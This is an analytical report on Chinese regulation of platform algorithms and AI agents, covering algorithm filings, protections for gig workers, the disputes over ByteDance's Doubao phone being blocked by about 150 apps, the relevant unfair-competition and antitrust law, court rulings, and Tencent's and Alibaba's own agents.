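In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking video A and a 1% chance of sharing it. For video B, both chances are 4%. If a like and a share both count as 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08, so Douyin shows A first. If a share counts as 5, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.24, and the order reverses. What people see therefore depends on the weights, which Douyin doesn't appear to have published. Outsiders now know what kind of calculation Douyin does but can't check any result.

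In January 2026 CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that platforms for everyday services must avoid. It covers food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel, ticketing and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed trial implementation of negative list of algorithms* (2026), mobile payment. On 3 February CAC told representatives of 19 platforms to fix the problems on the list, as MLex reported in *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026).

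Three months later CAC counted 63 improvements and 139 commitments from 14 major platforms, TechNode reports. The companies promised not to charge people different prices for the same product under identical conditions because of their browsing history, purchasing power or past spending. Several also promised not to assign orders differently because of a worker's gender, age or order history, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026).

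CAC complained that some platforms had corrected only some of their problems or wouldn't act until their competitors did. Waiting is rational, because if one delivery company gives its riders more time and the others don't, its food arrives later and it loses customers. Unlike separate filings, a common deadline solves this by making all the companies change at once.

### Food delivery riders

Article 20 requires companies that dispatch workers by algorithm to protect the workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders, set pay and measure working time. The Chinese public had known about the problem since September 2020, when the magazine *Renwu* described riders who ran red lights because the system kept shortening the time allowed for deliveries.

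The Provisions set no penalty of their own for breaking this article and refer officials to other laws. But delivery riders mostly fall outside traditional employment law, as Tang (2026) notes in *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers*. Officials therefore had few means of punishing companies that breached their duty to riders.

Officials have mostly used guidance instead. In 2025 several Shanghai agencies jointly explained SAMR's recommended industry standard to the city's three big delivery platforms and pressed them to improve their rules on pay, safety and hours, according to the city market regulator's reply to local legislators (上海市市场监督管理局, *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复*, 2026).

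Riders have seen real changes:

- Meituan replaced deductions for lateness with a points system, which it extended to the whole country in 2025. It also reminds riders to rest after eight hours of deliveries and logs them off after twelve, according to 凤凰网's *美团推进算法治理优化* (2026).
- In parts of Suzhou, since late July 2026, the app has recorded how long a rider waits at red lights and added that time to the deadline. Meituan, Taobao Shangou and JD.com promised to try this in parts of Beijing, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026).
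- Platforms now show customers a delivery window instead of an exact minute.

Meituan also pays riders for obeying traffic signals. It says it gave out 70 million yuan in nearly 1.28 million awards in 2025, or about 55 yuan each. Zhao Lei, of Meituan's research institute, told Xinhua that the company had explained its algorithms to riders in 11 rounds of disclosure.

Several bodies can claim credit for ending the late fines. Meituan says it ended them nationwide in 2025. CAC reported in May 2026 that platforms had largely dropped them. In November the official union body, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, listed their complete abolition at Meituan and Taobao Shangou among the results of its negotiations. The union's agreements cover 18 platforms and more than 25 million workers, according to 凤凰网's *18家平台完成算法协商* (2026). They also commit the freight platform Huolala to cutting its commission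 to about 9%, and give people a larger role in deciding who was at fault when something goes wrong. The 2024 campaign and Meituan's competition for riders with JD.com and Alibaba may also have helped end the fines.

Not every rider welcomes the protection. In *"防疲劳"机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (2026), *Workers' Daily* interviewed Wan Denghui, whom Meituan's anti-fatigue system had forced off more than 200 times in a little over a year. Wan said he was less tired now, but he had worked such long days because he needed the money. Other riders in his position could open a rival's app after Meituan logs them off.

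Ride-hailing drivers have gained less from the rules. A field study in four cities (刘, 张 and 周, 2026) found drivers "nursing" their accounts, which means they keep working to protect their account's weight in the dispatch system even when the extra hours no longer pay. The study is strongly Marxist in its view of platforms, and its fieldwork may predate the promise not to dispatch by order history. Still, drivers can't easily tell whether a platform has kept that promise.

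Binding rules may follow. In April 2026 the government told platforms to submit their algorithms for review and to consult workers' representatives (Bloomberg, *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms*, 2026). In October the labour ministry published a 54-article draft of the first national regulations specifically for gig workers (Yicai Global, *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*, 2026). The draft would secure minimum pay and rest and limit arbitrary fines. Analysts in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) warned that financial pressure, differing work arrangements and weak enforcement could limit its effect.

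### Review, inventory or leverage?

Filing was a weak review of recommendation algorithms. Companies file after launch, officials check that the documents are complete, and the maximum fine for not filing is 100,000 yuan. CAC may have studied some of the self-assessments closely, but it hasn't published a case in which a filing led it to change an app's rankings. Generative AI services get a stricter check, though it focuses on security and content.

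Filing worked better as an inventory. Before 2022, no official could have listed the main algorithms in use, who ran them and in which products. An agency that wants to question every company dispatching riders can now start from the filings.

It is harder to say whether filing also gave CAC leverage. Sheehan and Du expected the registry to support further demands, and further demands followed in 2024 and 2026. But officials could have written them without the registry. For example, anyone who had read about delivery riders in 2020 would have known to put late fines on the negative list. The demands that had the most effect were about results, such as no deductions for lateness, and riders could see for themselves whether platforms complied.

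### Could an agent fit into an entry?

Weibo's formula for hot searches is vague, but it applies to every topic on the list. An agent has no such formula, because a language model interprets each request afresh. WeChat's assistant sent 甄's coffee order through Meituan, but it could have used Luckin's own mini-program if the request had been slightly different or the model had been updated.

If WeChat filled in the same six fields as Gaode for its assistant, it might give the principle as understanding the user's request and calling a suitable service, and the purpose as helping users get things done. Those answers would be accurate but wouldn't help an official find out why Meituan got the order. Even the algorithm type would be unclear, because an agent generates text, searches and ranks during a single purchase.

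The duty to update a filing wouldn't help much either. A company has to update it when the filed information changes, but an agent can start choosing differently without any such change, for example because a merchant rewrote the description of its mini-program.

Other facts about an agent stay stable enough to file. An operator could list the services its agent can call, the payments it receives from them, and the steps at which the user must confirm. A change in any of these would be a clear reason to update the entry.

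Officials would need records to check the choices an assistant makes. Article 28 of the Provisions already requires companies to preserve network logs and to give inspectors technical help and data. With the logs of ten thousand coffee orders, an inspector could count how often the assistant opened Meituan when the customer had asked for Luckin, and check whether that share rose after the two companies signed a deal.

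## May a platform shut out an AI agent that its user has authorised?

In practice, Chinese platforms can shut out an agent that a user has authorised. By mid-October 2026 the owners of about 150 Chinese apps, including WeChat, Taobao and Alipay, had refused to let ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, operate them, and ByteDance had promised to respect each refusal. The law is less settled. Chinese courts have ruled against companies whose software interfered with other companies' products, but none seems to have decided whether an app may turn away an agent that its user has switched on. The existing rulings don't settle this, because a court can forbid an agent to get around an app's defences without deciding whether the app was entitled to put them up.

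### The first Doubao phone

At the start of December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153 in a limited edition, with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into the operating system. Android normally stops one app from pressing buttons in another unless the phone's manufacturer has approved the first app at system level. ZTE gave Doubao that permission, which ByteDance couldn't have obtained by releasing Doubao as an ordinary app in an app store.

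When a user asked for a coffee, the assistant took a picture of the screen and sent it to ByteDance's servers, where a model chose what to press. The phone pressed it, took another picture, and repeated this until the order was ready. The coffee app received the same taps as it would from a finger. An industry expert cited by Sacks said that the servers did not store the pictures or use them for training, and that the phone remembered a user's preferences only if the user turned on a memory function. ByteDance said it used the system permission only with the user's explicit consent.

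WeChat users with the phone soon reported being logged out. WeChat said the phone had triggered its security controls. On 3 December ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, and Taobao and Alipay blocked the phone too. Two days later ByteDance announced that the assistant would also stay out of banking and payment apps and some competitive games, and would stop collecting points and rewards for its users. ByteDance said it hoped for clear rules and warned against a blanket rejection of users' right to use AI.

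ByteDance had given up banking, ranked games and collecting rewards, the uses that were hardest to defend. A bank has to know who is moving the money, players in a ranked game lose places to anyone who lets a machine play, and companies offer rewards to attract people's attention. ByteDance kept shopping and food ordering, where the objections were at least partly about who controls the customer.

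Some members of the public also worried about the phone. Sacks describes a video, since removed, in which a user found their bank balance visible on another device logged in to the same Doubao account. A user who agreed to let an assistant tap the screen might not have expected their balance to appear on another device.

### Asking the apps to refuse

In June 2026 the pseudonymous columnist 浪潮不癫 (2026) reported in *智能体第一案，判了什么* that ByteDance was negotiating with app owners one by one before releasing a second phone, and might already have a deal with Alibaba. The consumer version of the assistant came out on 14 September, and the phone carrying it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later.

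This time ByteDance published rules for apps, called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). According to *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单* (罗, 2026), a developer can block all of the assistant's actions in its app, or only certain ones, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. In principle, a shopping app could let the assistant compare prices but not check out.

For the first 30 days the assistant stayed out of other companies' apps by default. 杨 (2026) explains in *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列* that on 14 October ByteDance began letting it into apps whose developers hadn't refused, in stages according to risk. Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance says it will then stop promptly. ByteDance therefore treats a developer's failure to refuse as permission. *算力不再是AI Agent的天花板，生态围墙才是？*, a commentary in 钛媒体, compares the protocol to robots.txt, the file that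 lists which pages of a website search engines should leave alone.

The owners of the biggest apps did not stay silent. 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) gives these figures for 14 October:

| Owner | Apps that refused |
| --- | --- |
| Tencent and affiliates, including WeChat, QQ and the game Honor of Kings | 66 |
| Alibaba and affiliates, including Taobao, Alipay and Gaode | 23 |
| Kuaishou and affiliates | 14 |
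| Meituan and affiliates | 11 |
| Ezviz, which makes home cameras, and affiliates | 7 |
| Others, including Pinduoduo, the AI companies DeepSeek and Kimi, several banks and the three big telecom operators | 34 |

Reports that day gave totals between 151 and 155, and ByteDance marked the Tencent and Alibaba groups on its list as incomplete. Any deal ByteDance may have reached with Alibaba evidently did not cover screen operation.

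Owners of the phone can still open any of these apps and use them by hand (吕, 2026, *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*). In September, however, some users who logged in to Honor of Kings on the NaviX Ultra got warnings about an abnormal environment or were forced offline. Tencent's game rules ban unauthorised third-party software and systems. ByteDance said it was talking to Tencent and advised users not to keep trying to log in. In that case Tencent was blocking the customer's phone, whether or not the customer wanted an agent to play.

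### Why apps refuse

The reason apps give most readily for blocking agents is fraud control. Payment and messaging companies look for stolen accounts by checking the device, login location and user behaviour. These checks can have trouble telling a user's agent from a thief using remote-control software. Banks had this problem with the Doubao phone, and they want to detect theft before the money is gone.

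Another reason to shut out an agent is to protect people who haven't agreed to its access. A WeChat user can let an assistant read their own messages, but a group chat also contains other members' messages. China's Personal Information Protection Law exempts people who handle information for personal or family purposes, so a user may show the chat to a friend. A company that processes screenshots of the chat on its own servers probably can't use that exemption.

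App owners also worry about responsibility. 浪潮不癫 asks whom a customer would blame if their address and phone number leaked while an agent was ordering through Meituan. According to 钛媒体, there are no clear standards for dividing liability for transactions that an agent makes by operating the screen, or for spotting abnormal ones, so refusing is the least risky choice for a bank.

Platforms also stand to lose money, because an agent that goes straight to a purchase skips the app's advertising. 钛媒体 says that the app would become a back office taking orders from someone else's assistant. AI companies have a similar worry, because a rival's agent could collect their users' conversations or probe what their models can do.

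The refusals suggest that money mattered a good deal. If Taobao and Pinduoduo had worried only about payments, they could have barred the assistant from checking out and still let it compare prices. Instead, both are listed among the apps that refused it. Protecting income is a reasonable motive, since advertising and commissions pay for the search engine the agent would use, but it's a weaker reason to overrule a customer than preventing theft.

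### The Nanfang study of six phones

The best evidence on the security question is the study of six phones that Sacks described. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a think tank affiliated with the Chinese media group Southern Finance Omnimedia, produced the study and also interviewed phone makers, engineers and legal scholars.

The agents in the study could switch on the accessibility service without telling the user, and some kept it on after finishing a task. They could read sensitive data, including bank card passwords and chat logs. An agent that had hailed a taxi through Didi could therefore have kept reading while the user logged in to a bank.

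In theory, users were asked for consent before the service started and could switch it off, but the researchers called the situation in practice "rather chaotic".

These findings support the platforms' security argument and weaken the idea that the user has authorised the agent. Someone who asks for a taxi hasn't agreed to let an assistant read their bank password an hour later. An app can't detect from a tap whether the user properly consented.

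The findings don't show that apps have to shut agents out, though. Phone makers could ask for consent each time and switch the permission off after each task. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, has proposed standards under which an assistant would hand control back to the user before a risky step such as a payment. App owners who block the accessibility service to keep agents out would also lock out blind customers.

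The study also provides little information about the Doubao phone, whose agent had a deeper permission from the manufacturer and didn't need the accessibility service. The phone's users knew they had bought an agent phone, but the agent was harder for apps to detect.

### The case for the user's choice

The fullest defence of agents came from a seminar of Chinese academics on 23 August 2026, described in *专家热议智能体治理边界* (2026), a report by the news site The Paper. The academics broadly agreed that an agent that works through the screen with its user's full consent doesn't also need the app's consent.

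Most of them started from the idea that the agent is the user's tool. Tang Linyao, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, compared the relationship to agency and mandate contracts in the Civil Code, under which the agent's acts count as the user's. Ge Jiangqiu, a law professor at Fudan University, relied on the consumer protection law, which gives customers the right to choose for themselves. Li Zishuo, an economist at Renmin University, compared screen operation to asking a friend to look at your phone and press the buttons for you.

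Liang Weiliang, of China Agricultural University, argued that China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws don't mention double authorisation, and that the dispute is about who gets to direct user traffic. He added that the China Software Industry Association's latest standard drops an earlier requirement for double authorisation and emphasises the user's control instead.

Gao Qingchun, a law lecturer at Tianjin University, argued that an agent that needs the platform's permission to work has to satisfy the platform as well as its user. An agent that can compare prices on Taobao only while Alibaba allows it has a reason not to send too many customers to Pinduoduo.

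The friend comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a friend doesn't usually work for the shop's competitor, send screenshots to that competitor's servers, or do the same for a million other customers. The Paper's account quotes only people who favour the agents and includes no reply from the platforms.

The scholars still accepted limits on what an agent may do for its user. Sun Jin, a law professor at Wuhan University, distinguished ordinary delegation from malicious scraping that damages another company's business. Zeng Tian, of the University of International Business and Economics, said the legal test was whether the agent had gone beyond the user's authorisation or bypassed technical measures. The second condition gives app owners a lot of power, since they decide which technical measures to use.

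### When an agent breaks unfair-competition law

China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect in October 2025. One of its internet clauses forbids a company to use improper means, including fraud, coercion, and avoiding or breaking technical management measures, to obtain or use data that another company lawfully holds. The clause applies only if the conduct also harms the other company's lawful interests and disrupts competition.

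Suppose an agent opens a shopping app in which the user is already logged in, reads ten prices and picks the lowest. It is hard to call that improper, because the agent has seen only what the user could see and hasn't bypassed any security. Scale may change the answer. Han Kun's *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (2026), a law-firm note about training data, says that large-scale scraping without permission may be unfair competition if it substantially replaces the original service. If the agent's owner kept the prices from a million such visits and used them to build its own shopping guide, that would be much closer to unfair competition.

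If the shopping app adds a test that only a human should pass, and the agent imitates a human to get through, that looks like avoiding a technical measure, even though the user and the task are the same. An app's owner can therefore make screen operation much riskier for an agent company by adding such a test.

The Doubao phone's agent sent taps that an app could hardly distinguish from a person's. A platform might argue that this alone avoided its fraud controls. ByteDance could answer that a phone carrying out its owner's instructions isn't pretending to be anyone. SAEP has made the platform's argument less pressing for the apps on the list, because the assistant no longer operates them. If the assistant operated WeChat after WeChat had formally refused, ByteDance would find it hard to claim good faith. The case is less clear for an app that never replied, since the app's owner didn't agree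 that silence would count as consent.

### When a block breaks it

The same law also protects agents, because it bars a company from maliciously making its product incompatible with one that another company lawfully provides. SAMR's 2024 rules on online competition list factors for officials to consider, including whether the company knew the harm it would cause, whether it targeted a particular competitor, how consumers were affected, what is normal in the industry, and whether the company had a good reason.

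Tencent and Alibaba knew that their refusals would damage the assistant, which is designed to operate apps. It is harder to show that they were targeting ByteDance. Sacks mentions reports that, a few weeks before the Doubao phone came out, WeChat may have stopped Huawei's assistant from starting calls. WeChat later opened a narrow interface to Honor. Tencent seems to prefer connections it controls, whoever makes the phone. It might also cite the long list of companies that refused as evidence that refusing is normal in the industry, although many of them compete with ByteDance.

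The reasons also differ between apps. A bank can easily justify refusing an agent, but DeepSeek's chat app handles no payments, so its owner would have to justify a refusal by the need to protect its service and its users' conversations. Lockouts from Honor of Kings are harder to defend than an entry on the list, because the customer loses access to the whole game. A competitive game has a good reason to stop machine play, but Tencent would need to explain why it couldn't do that without forcing people offline.

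ByteDance has already lost a similar case. Weibo used its robots.txt file to keep out ByteDance's crawler while admitting others. ByteDance sued for unfair competition and won at first, but in 2021 the Beijing High People's Court overturned the ruling and treated Weibo's choice as a legitimate business decision. ByteDance could argue that the Doubao phone is different because it acts for a logged-in user, which a crawler does not. A court that followed the Weibo case would still give app owners broad discretion to refuse access.

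The law protects only products that a company provides lawfully, so if judges decided that an agent was bypassing technical measures, its owner would probably lose the incompatibility claim before they considered the platform's motives.

### Refusal to deal

The Anti-Monopoly Law forbids dominant companies from refusing to deal without good reason. Wu Peicheng, a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, told the August seminar that a super-platform would very likely break this rule if it closed its interfaces or blocked devices carrying an agent.

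That seems too confident, partly because the rule applies only to dominant companies, which rules out Kimi, DeepSeek and most others on the list. WeChat is the best candidate for dominance, but in 2014 the Supreme People's Court held that Tencent wasn't dominant in messaging even with more than 80% of users. SAMR did find Alibaba dominant in online retail, using figures from 2019 and earlier, but Alibaba has lost ground since.

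ByteDance would also have to identify a deal it was refused, but in December 2025 its agent entered other companies' apps without asking for one. The position is clearer now because SAEP amounts to a request for a deal. A user might have a better claim than ByteDance. A WeChat customer who can't log in from a particular phone has lost an existing service, and could argue that Tencent attached an unreasonable condition to it.

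The platform could then give reasons for its refusal. Under the 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms, a platform may refuse to deal if the other party endangers the security of transactions, or if dealing would unduly damage the platform's interests. The guidelines also treat some platforms as essential facilities, which must deal on reasonable terms. To identify these, officials consider whether competitors could use or build an alternative, how much they depend on the platform, and how opening it would affect its owner. WeChat could plausibly qualify for an agent that needs to send messages, since the user's friends are there. A food delivery app would be less likely to qualify, because the agent could order from another one.

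### The user's data and double authorisation

The Personal Information Protection Law gives users the right to ask a company for a copy of their data, or to ask it to transfer the data to another company. Since January 2025, regulations have required the company to provide a way to transfer the data if it can verify the user's identity, the transfer is technically feasible and doesn't harm other people, and the user agreed to provide the data or the company collected it under a contract.

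A Taobao customer could try to use this right to send their order history to ByteDance, whose assistant Doubao could then learn which coffee they like. The right wouldn't let Doubao order the coffee, because it covers copying data, not acting in an account. A request to transfer other people's chat messages would probably fail the test about harm to others.

Double authorisation also comes from a dispute over copying data. In 2016 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled against Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken information about Weibo users both through Weibo's interface and outside it. The court said that a company using such an interface needed the platform's consent as well as the user's. Platforms now want to apply this requirement to agents that don't use such an interface.

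Under the stronger version of the principle, an agent must stay out of an app until the app's operator permits it to enter. Under the weaker version, it may enter until the operator objects, which is roughly how SAEP works. ByteDance has accepted the weaker version in practice without conceding that the law requires it. The difference is large for a small app that nobody at ByteDance has time to negotiate with, but both versions lead to the same result for WeChat.

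### What the courts have decided

China's three internet courts have handled disputes over online unfair competition and online data since November 2025 (吴, 2026, *云端司法护航8年*). The Guangzhou Internet Court issued the most important order on agents so far.

On 30 April 2026 the Guangzhou Internet Court granted an injunction against an open-source agent that used the accessibility service to tap, swipe and type for its users. A platform, which 浪潮不癫 doesn't name, complained that the agent used system-level permissions without authorisation and bypassed the platform's technical measures. The court ordered the defendant to stop offering the software for download, stop bypassing the measures, and delete its tutorials and the relevant data. The defendant argued that its software was open source and non-profit, but the court didn't accept this as an excuse.

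MLex's *China court orders halt to AI agent in landmark unfair competition case* (2026) describes the order more broadly, as a requirement to stop developing and operating the agent. If the order only required the developer to stop avoiding the technical measures, the developer could still release a new version that did not access the platform.

浪潮不癫 reads the ruling as clearly prohibiting the Doubao phone's original approach. I don't think the ruling goes that far.

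The order is an interim one, which Chinese judges grant when a claim looks well founded and waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair. The court has not yet given a final judgment on whether the agent broke the law. The order is also based on the avoidance of technical measures, so it doesn't settle what happens when an app has none.

Proving avoidance will often be difficult. Zeng notes that such an agent communicates only with the user's phone, which then sends the instructions to the platform. Courts in Guangzhou have had some help with such questions since August 2026, when a shared centre opened to advise judges on technical matters, including algorithm audits.

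A week before the Guangzhou order, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court heard a case, described in the press as "traffic hijacking", in which an AI agent was the alleged victim. According to *人工智能月刊* (May 2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree, the plaintiff runs an AI app for search, research, writing and translation, which the court calls "K". Two of the defendants develop and run a keyboard app. When people used the keyboard in K, its search suggestions allegedly led them to the keyboard's own built-in AI model and covered K's screen. A third defendant runs a points-redemption service for the keyboard app. The plaintiff wants 100 million yuan, a public statement and an end to the practice. The judges reserved their decision.

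If the plaintiff wins, agents would gain protection from software that sits above them on the phone, but they would also have to follow the same rule. A system-level assistant that noticed someone shopping in Taobao and steered them to ByteDance's own shops on Douyin would be doing much the same thing the keyboard is accused of.

On 9 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published nine typical cases on unfair competition, which guide lower courts but don't bind them. None concerns an AI agent's access to an app, but two are close enough to be useful. The court's summary, 最高人民法院 (2026), describes the first in detail.

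A browser offered a "reading mode" for a website that sells online novels. It rebuilt the pages without the buttons for logging in, paying, tipping authors and subscribing. It added its own AI reading assistant, promoted a paid AI membership and inserted links that led readers towards pirated copies. The Chaoyang District People's Court in Beijing found that this went well beyond filtering advertisements or simplifying a page, and awarded the website 1.1 million yuan.

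An agent also hides the page from its user, but the shop still gets paid when the user buys through the agent. The cases are more alike if the agent's owner replaces the shop's membership offers with its own, because the judges objected to a company that removed another's paid functions and sold its own in the same place.

The second case involved a device that tapped a phone's screen. Its maker sold it to delivery riders, who connected it to their work app to refresh the order list and grab orders faster than a person could. 第一财经 reports that sales came to several million yuan, and that a court in Guangzhou's Huangpu district ordered the maker to pay the platform's operators 3 million yuan. The court found that the device harmed the operators, other riders, merchants and customers.

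The riders' consent did not protect the gadget's maker, although they had bought the gadget and wanted it to tap for them. But riders compete for a limited number of orders, so each one the gadget took was lost to another rider. Letting an agent order noodles takes nothing from other customers, but a court could easily apply the riders' case to an agent that buys concert tickets the second they go on sale, because other customers lose the chance to buy them.

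The Supreme People's Court also told judges to be cautious with the law's catch-all provision, which covers online interference that the specific clauses don't mention. The provision should apply to new conduct that is seriously harmful and clearly blameworthy. That may help an agent whose only interference is skipping advertisements.

Older case law is less encouraging for user-authorised agents. In 2014 the same court upheld a 5 million yuan award to Tencent against Qihoo 360, whose QQ Guard program let people remove advertising and functions from Tencent's messaging software. Users had installed the program themselves and chosen what to remove.

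Companies that objected to outside software have won the decided cases, usually against a defendant that did more than carry out a user's instructions. An American appeals court has lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent. The seminar scholars cited the ruling with approval, but it doesn't bind Chinese judges.

### Has any authority called a block an abuse?

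No Chinese regulator or court appears to have treated blocking an AI agent as an abuse of dominance or as malicious incompatibility. In December 2025, industry contacts in Beijing told Sacks that regulators were watching how the phone worked in practice before deciding what to do. A year later, the apps are still refusing access. SAMR held a press conference in June 2026 on standards for connecting agents, according to Merits & Tree's June bulletin. Standards can make it easier for an app to admit an agent, but they don't require it to.

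MIIT could have issued guidance, as it did on blocked links in 2021, though links were an easier subject.

Nobody seems to have pressed the authorities to decide the question either. The Trip.com case began with complaints from hotels. The natural complainant here is ByteDance, but it has reasons to hold back. It spent years suing Tencent over blocked links without winning a judgment, and it would have to defend its own agent's conduct in the same proceedings. It also owns Douyin, which makes money by keeping people watching. If ByteDance won a ruling that apps must admit any agent their users choose, Douyin would have to admit Tencent's and Alibaba's agents.

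## What changes when the super-app runs the agent itself?

While ByteDance was asking app owners to let its assistant into their apps, Tencent was testing an agent, Xiaowei, inside WeChat. Tencent alone decided where Xiaowei appeared and which services it could call. The effect on sellers is probably still small, because few WeChat users talk to Xiaowei on a given day.

### Xiaowei since June

*WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the June test covered a small group of people, who could type or speak their requests. Xiaowei ran mainly on WeChat's own language model and passed some questions to DeepSeek's. Tencent aimed for a full public release in the third quarter but missed that target. In its 18 November results announcement, it still described a staged test, now with more users and tasks.

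That day Tencent also gave its first usage figure for Xiaowei, 30 million daily users (凤凰网, *腾讯张军谈Q3财报*, 2026). That is about 2% of WeChat's monthly accounts. Users can now reach Xiaowei from more than 30 places in the app, including the social feed and the video section, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on Tencent's earnings call.

Tencent's president, Liu Chiping, told analysts that Xiaowei was weaker than Meta's assistant, Muse, because Tencent wanted an adequate assistant that it could offer to all 1.4 billion WeChat users. He expected Xiaowei to catch up within 12 to 18 months. Xiaowei uses a fairly small model, and Liu said that serving everyone on WeChat would cost less per quarter than Tencent spent on its other assistant, Yuanbao, early in 2026.

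TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature* (2026) describes a limited trial, also run by Tencent, in which one user's Xiaowei contacts a friend's Xiaowei to arrange a meal or compare schedules. The two users give authorisation and make the main decisions.

### How merchants join

Merchants can join through an automatic mode or a development mode. 王智远 (2026), writing on 虎嗅网, inferred how the automatic mode probably works from papers WeChat's AI team published over the past year. One model finds the right button in a picture of the page. Another predicts what will happen after a tap, and training on its synthetic data raised the success rate in unfamiliar mini-programs by 21.9%. A third, the weakest of the three, compares the page before and after the tap to check that it worked.

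If 王智远 is right, WeChat's automatic mode is a form of screen operation, the technique that WeChat refused to let ByteDance use. The important difference is that the merchant has agreed to it and has given WeChat its code. So WeChat can't argue that software should never press buttons for a person. It can only object over who gives permission and who is responsible for mistakes.

In the development mode, the merchant packages its functions as a "skill". CloudBase's *mp-skills*, documentation from Tencent's cloud service, lists a skill's contents as a description of the business, declarations of the functions the AI can call, and the code that runs them. The AI reads a user's request and selects a skill, according to a developer guide on 腾讯云, Tencent's cloud site. So the merchant writes part of the text that determines whether the AI selects it, much as shops once wrote their web pages to rank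 well in search engines.

Merchants can leave both modes off. Their mini-programs then keep working as before, but WeChat's AI can't recommend or call them, as 黄昱 at Wallstreetcn explains. 王智远 thinks merchants will have less of a real choice as people get used to ordering through the AI, because those that stay out will lose new customers. A noodle shop can still wait to join while Xiaowei has 30 million daily users, but it probably couldn't if Xiaowei had 500 million.

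Since January 2026, Tencent has also run a support programme that gives developers of AI mini-programs free cloud tools, 100 million tokens on Tencent's model, and promotion inside WeChat. None of the published terms seems to stop a merchant from joining another company's agent, so the programme isn't the exclusive dealing that SAMR has punished.

Other large companies joined Meituan and Didi in the first tests. Cheng's *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* (2026) names JD.com, KFC's Chinese business, Trip.com and the fashion marketplace Poizon. Caixin's *WeChat Opens AI Agent Ecosystem for Food Orders and Flight Bookings* (2026) adds Tongcheng, a travel site in which Tencent is a major shareholder. Neither list includes an Alibaba service. A user who asks for a hotel could be sent to Trip.com or Tongcheng, and as an investor Tencent profits from Tongcheng's success.

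### Commands from phone makers' assistants

Honor's assistant, Yoyo, was the first to use the interface that lets phone makers' assistants send WeChat messages and start calls. Chang (2026) notes in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* that Tencent had long denied outside assistants deep access to the app. By June the connection worked on three Honor phone series, which make up about half of the Honor phones in use, according to voiceofcontext. Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo were expected to follow.

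The phone's assistant passes a request to WeChat's agent, which carries it out, instead of tapping through WeChat itself. This is safer than having the assistant operate the screen, because it never sees the user's other chats, but it also limits the phone maker's role. If Tencent extended the connection to shopping, a phone assistant such as Yoyo could pass on a request for noodles, but WeChat's agent, Xiaowei, would still choose the seller.

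### Qwen and Alipay

Alibaba started earlier, in January 2026, when it connected its assistant, Qwen, to Taobao, Alipay, its travel site Fliggy and its map app Gaode so that people could order and pay within a chat. Because Qwen is a separate app, Alibaba had to attract users to it. A giveaway in February brought more than 10 million orders in nine hours, by Alibaba's count.

Self-preferencing is easier to see in Qwen than in Xiaowei. voiceofcontext notes that Qwen mostly links services that Alibaba owns, so a user who asks for lunch will usually get a seller on an Alibaba platform. This might not break any rule, since shoppers don't expect a supermarket's app to recommend another supermarket. It would become a problem if Alibaba presented Qwen as neutral, or if so many people shopped through it that sellers had no alternative.

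Besides testing its own agent, Alipay sells a payment service for other companies' AI assistants. It introduced the service in September 2025, starting with the assistant in Luckin's app, where customers could order and pay for coffee by speaking. Alipay refused to let the Doubao phone operate its app, but it is willing to process agents' purchases for a fee through a channel it controls.

| | Xiaowei | Qwen | Alipay |
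| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Tencent | Alibaba | Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate |
| Where people use it | Inside WeChat | Its own app | Inside Alipay |
| Shops it can reach | Mini-programs whose developers opt in | Mostly Alibaba's own services | Services inside Alipay |
| Payment | WeChat Pay | Alipay | Alipay |

Tencent owns fewer of the shops than Alibaba does, so it has less reason to favour particular sellers. That may be changing, because Tencent's November announcement mentions deeper links between Xiaowei and WeChat's own shop system, where merchants sell without an outside platform such as JD.com. Xiaowei could then send a request for running shoes to JD.com's mini-program or to a shop hosted by Tencent.

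### What Tencent gains

When Xiaowei suggests one seller instead of showing a list, customers can't find the others by scrolling. Many people will accept the first reasonable suggestion, since they use an agent to save effort.

Tencent also learns more about each purchase. When someone orders by hand, WeChat can see which mini-program they opened and what they paid. When they ask Xiaowei for noodles under 30 yuan, they also reveal the most they will pay. If the merchant's function accepts a maximum price, the AI may pass that number on, and the seller could then charge 29 yuan for a 22-yuan bowl. China's rules already ban unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits, but an official would have trouble telling the raised price from an ordinary menu price.

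Payment also goes through Tencent, because merchants in the development mode charge customers with WeChat's own functions, which open WeChat Pay. Tencent therefore knows whether each suggestion led to a sale, and it would need that information to charge merchants for suggestions.

Liu told analysts in November that Tencent could charge merchants and service providers a fee for matching their agents with users' agents, which 卫夕指北 calls a commission for the age of agents. Liu said that WeChat's existing businesses bring in several hundred billion yuan a year, that an extra 10% or 20% from AI would be considerable, and that the effect should be clear within 6 to 12 months.

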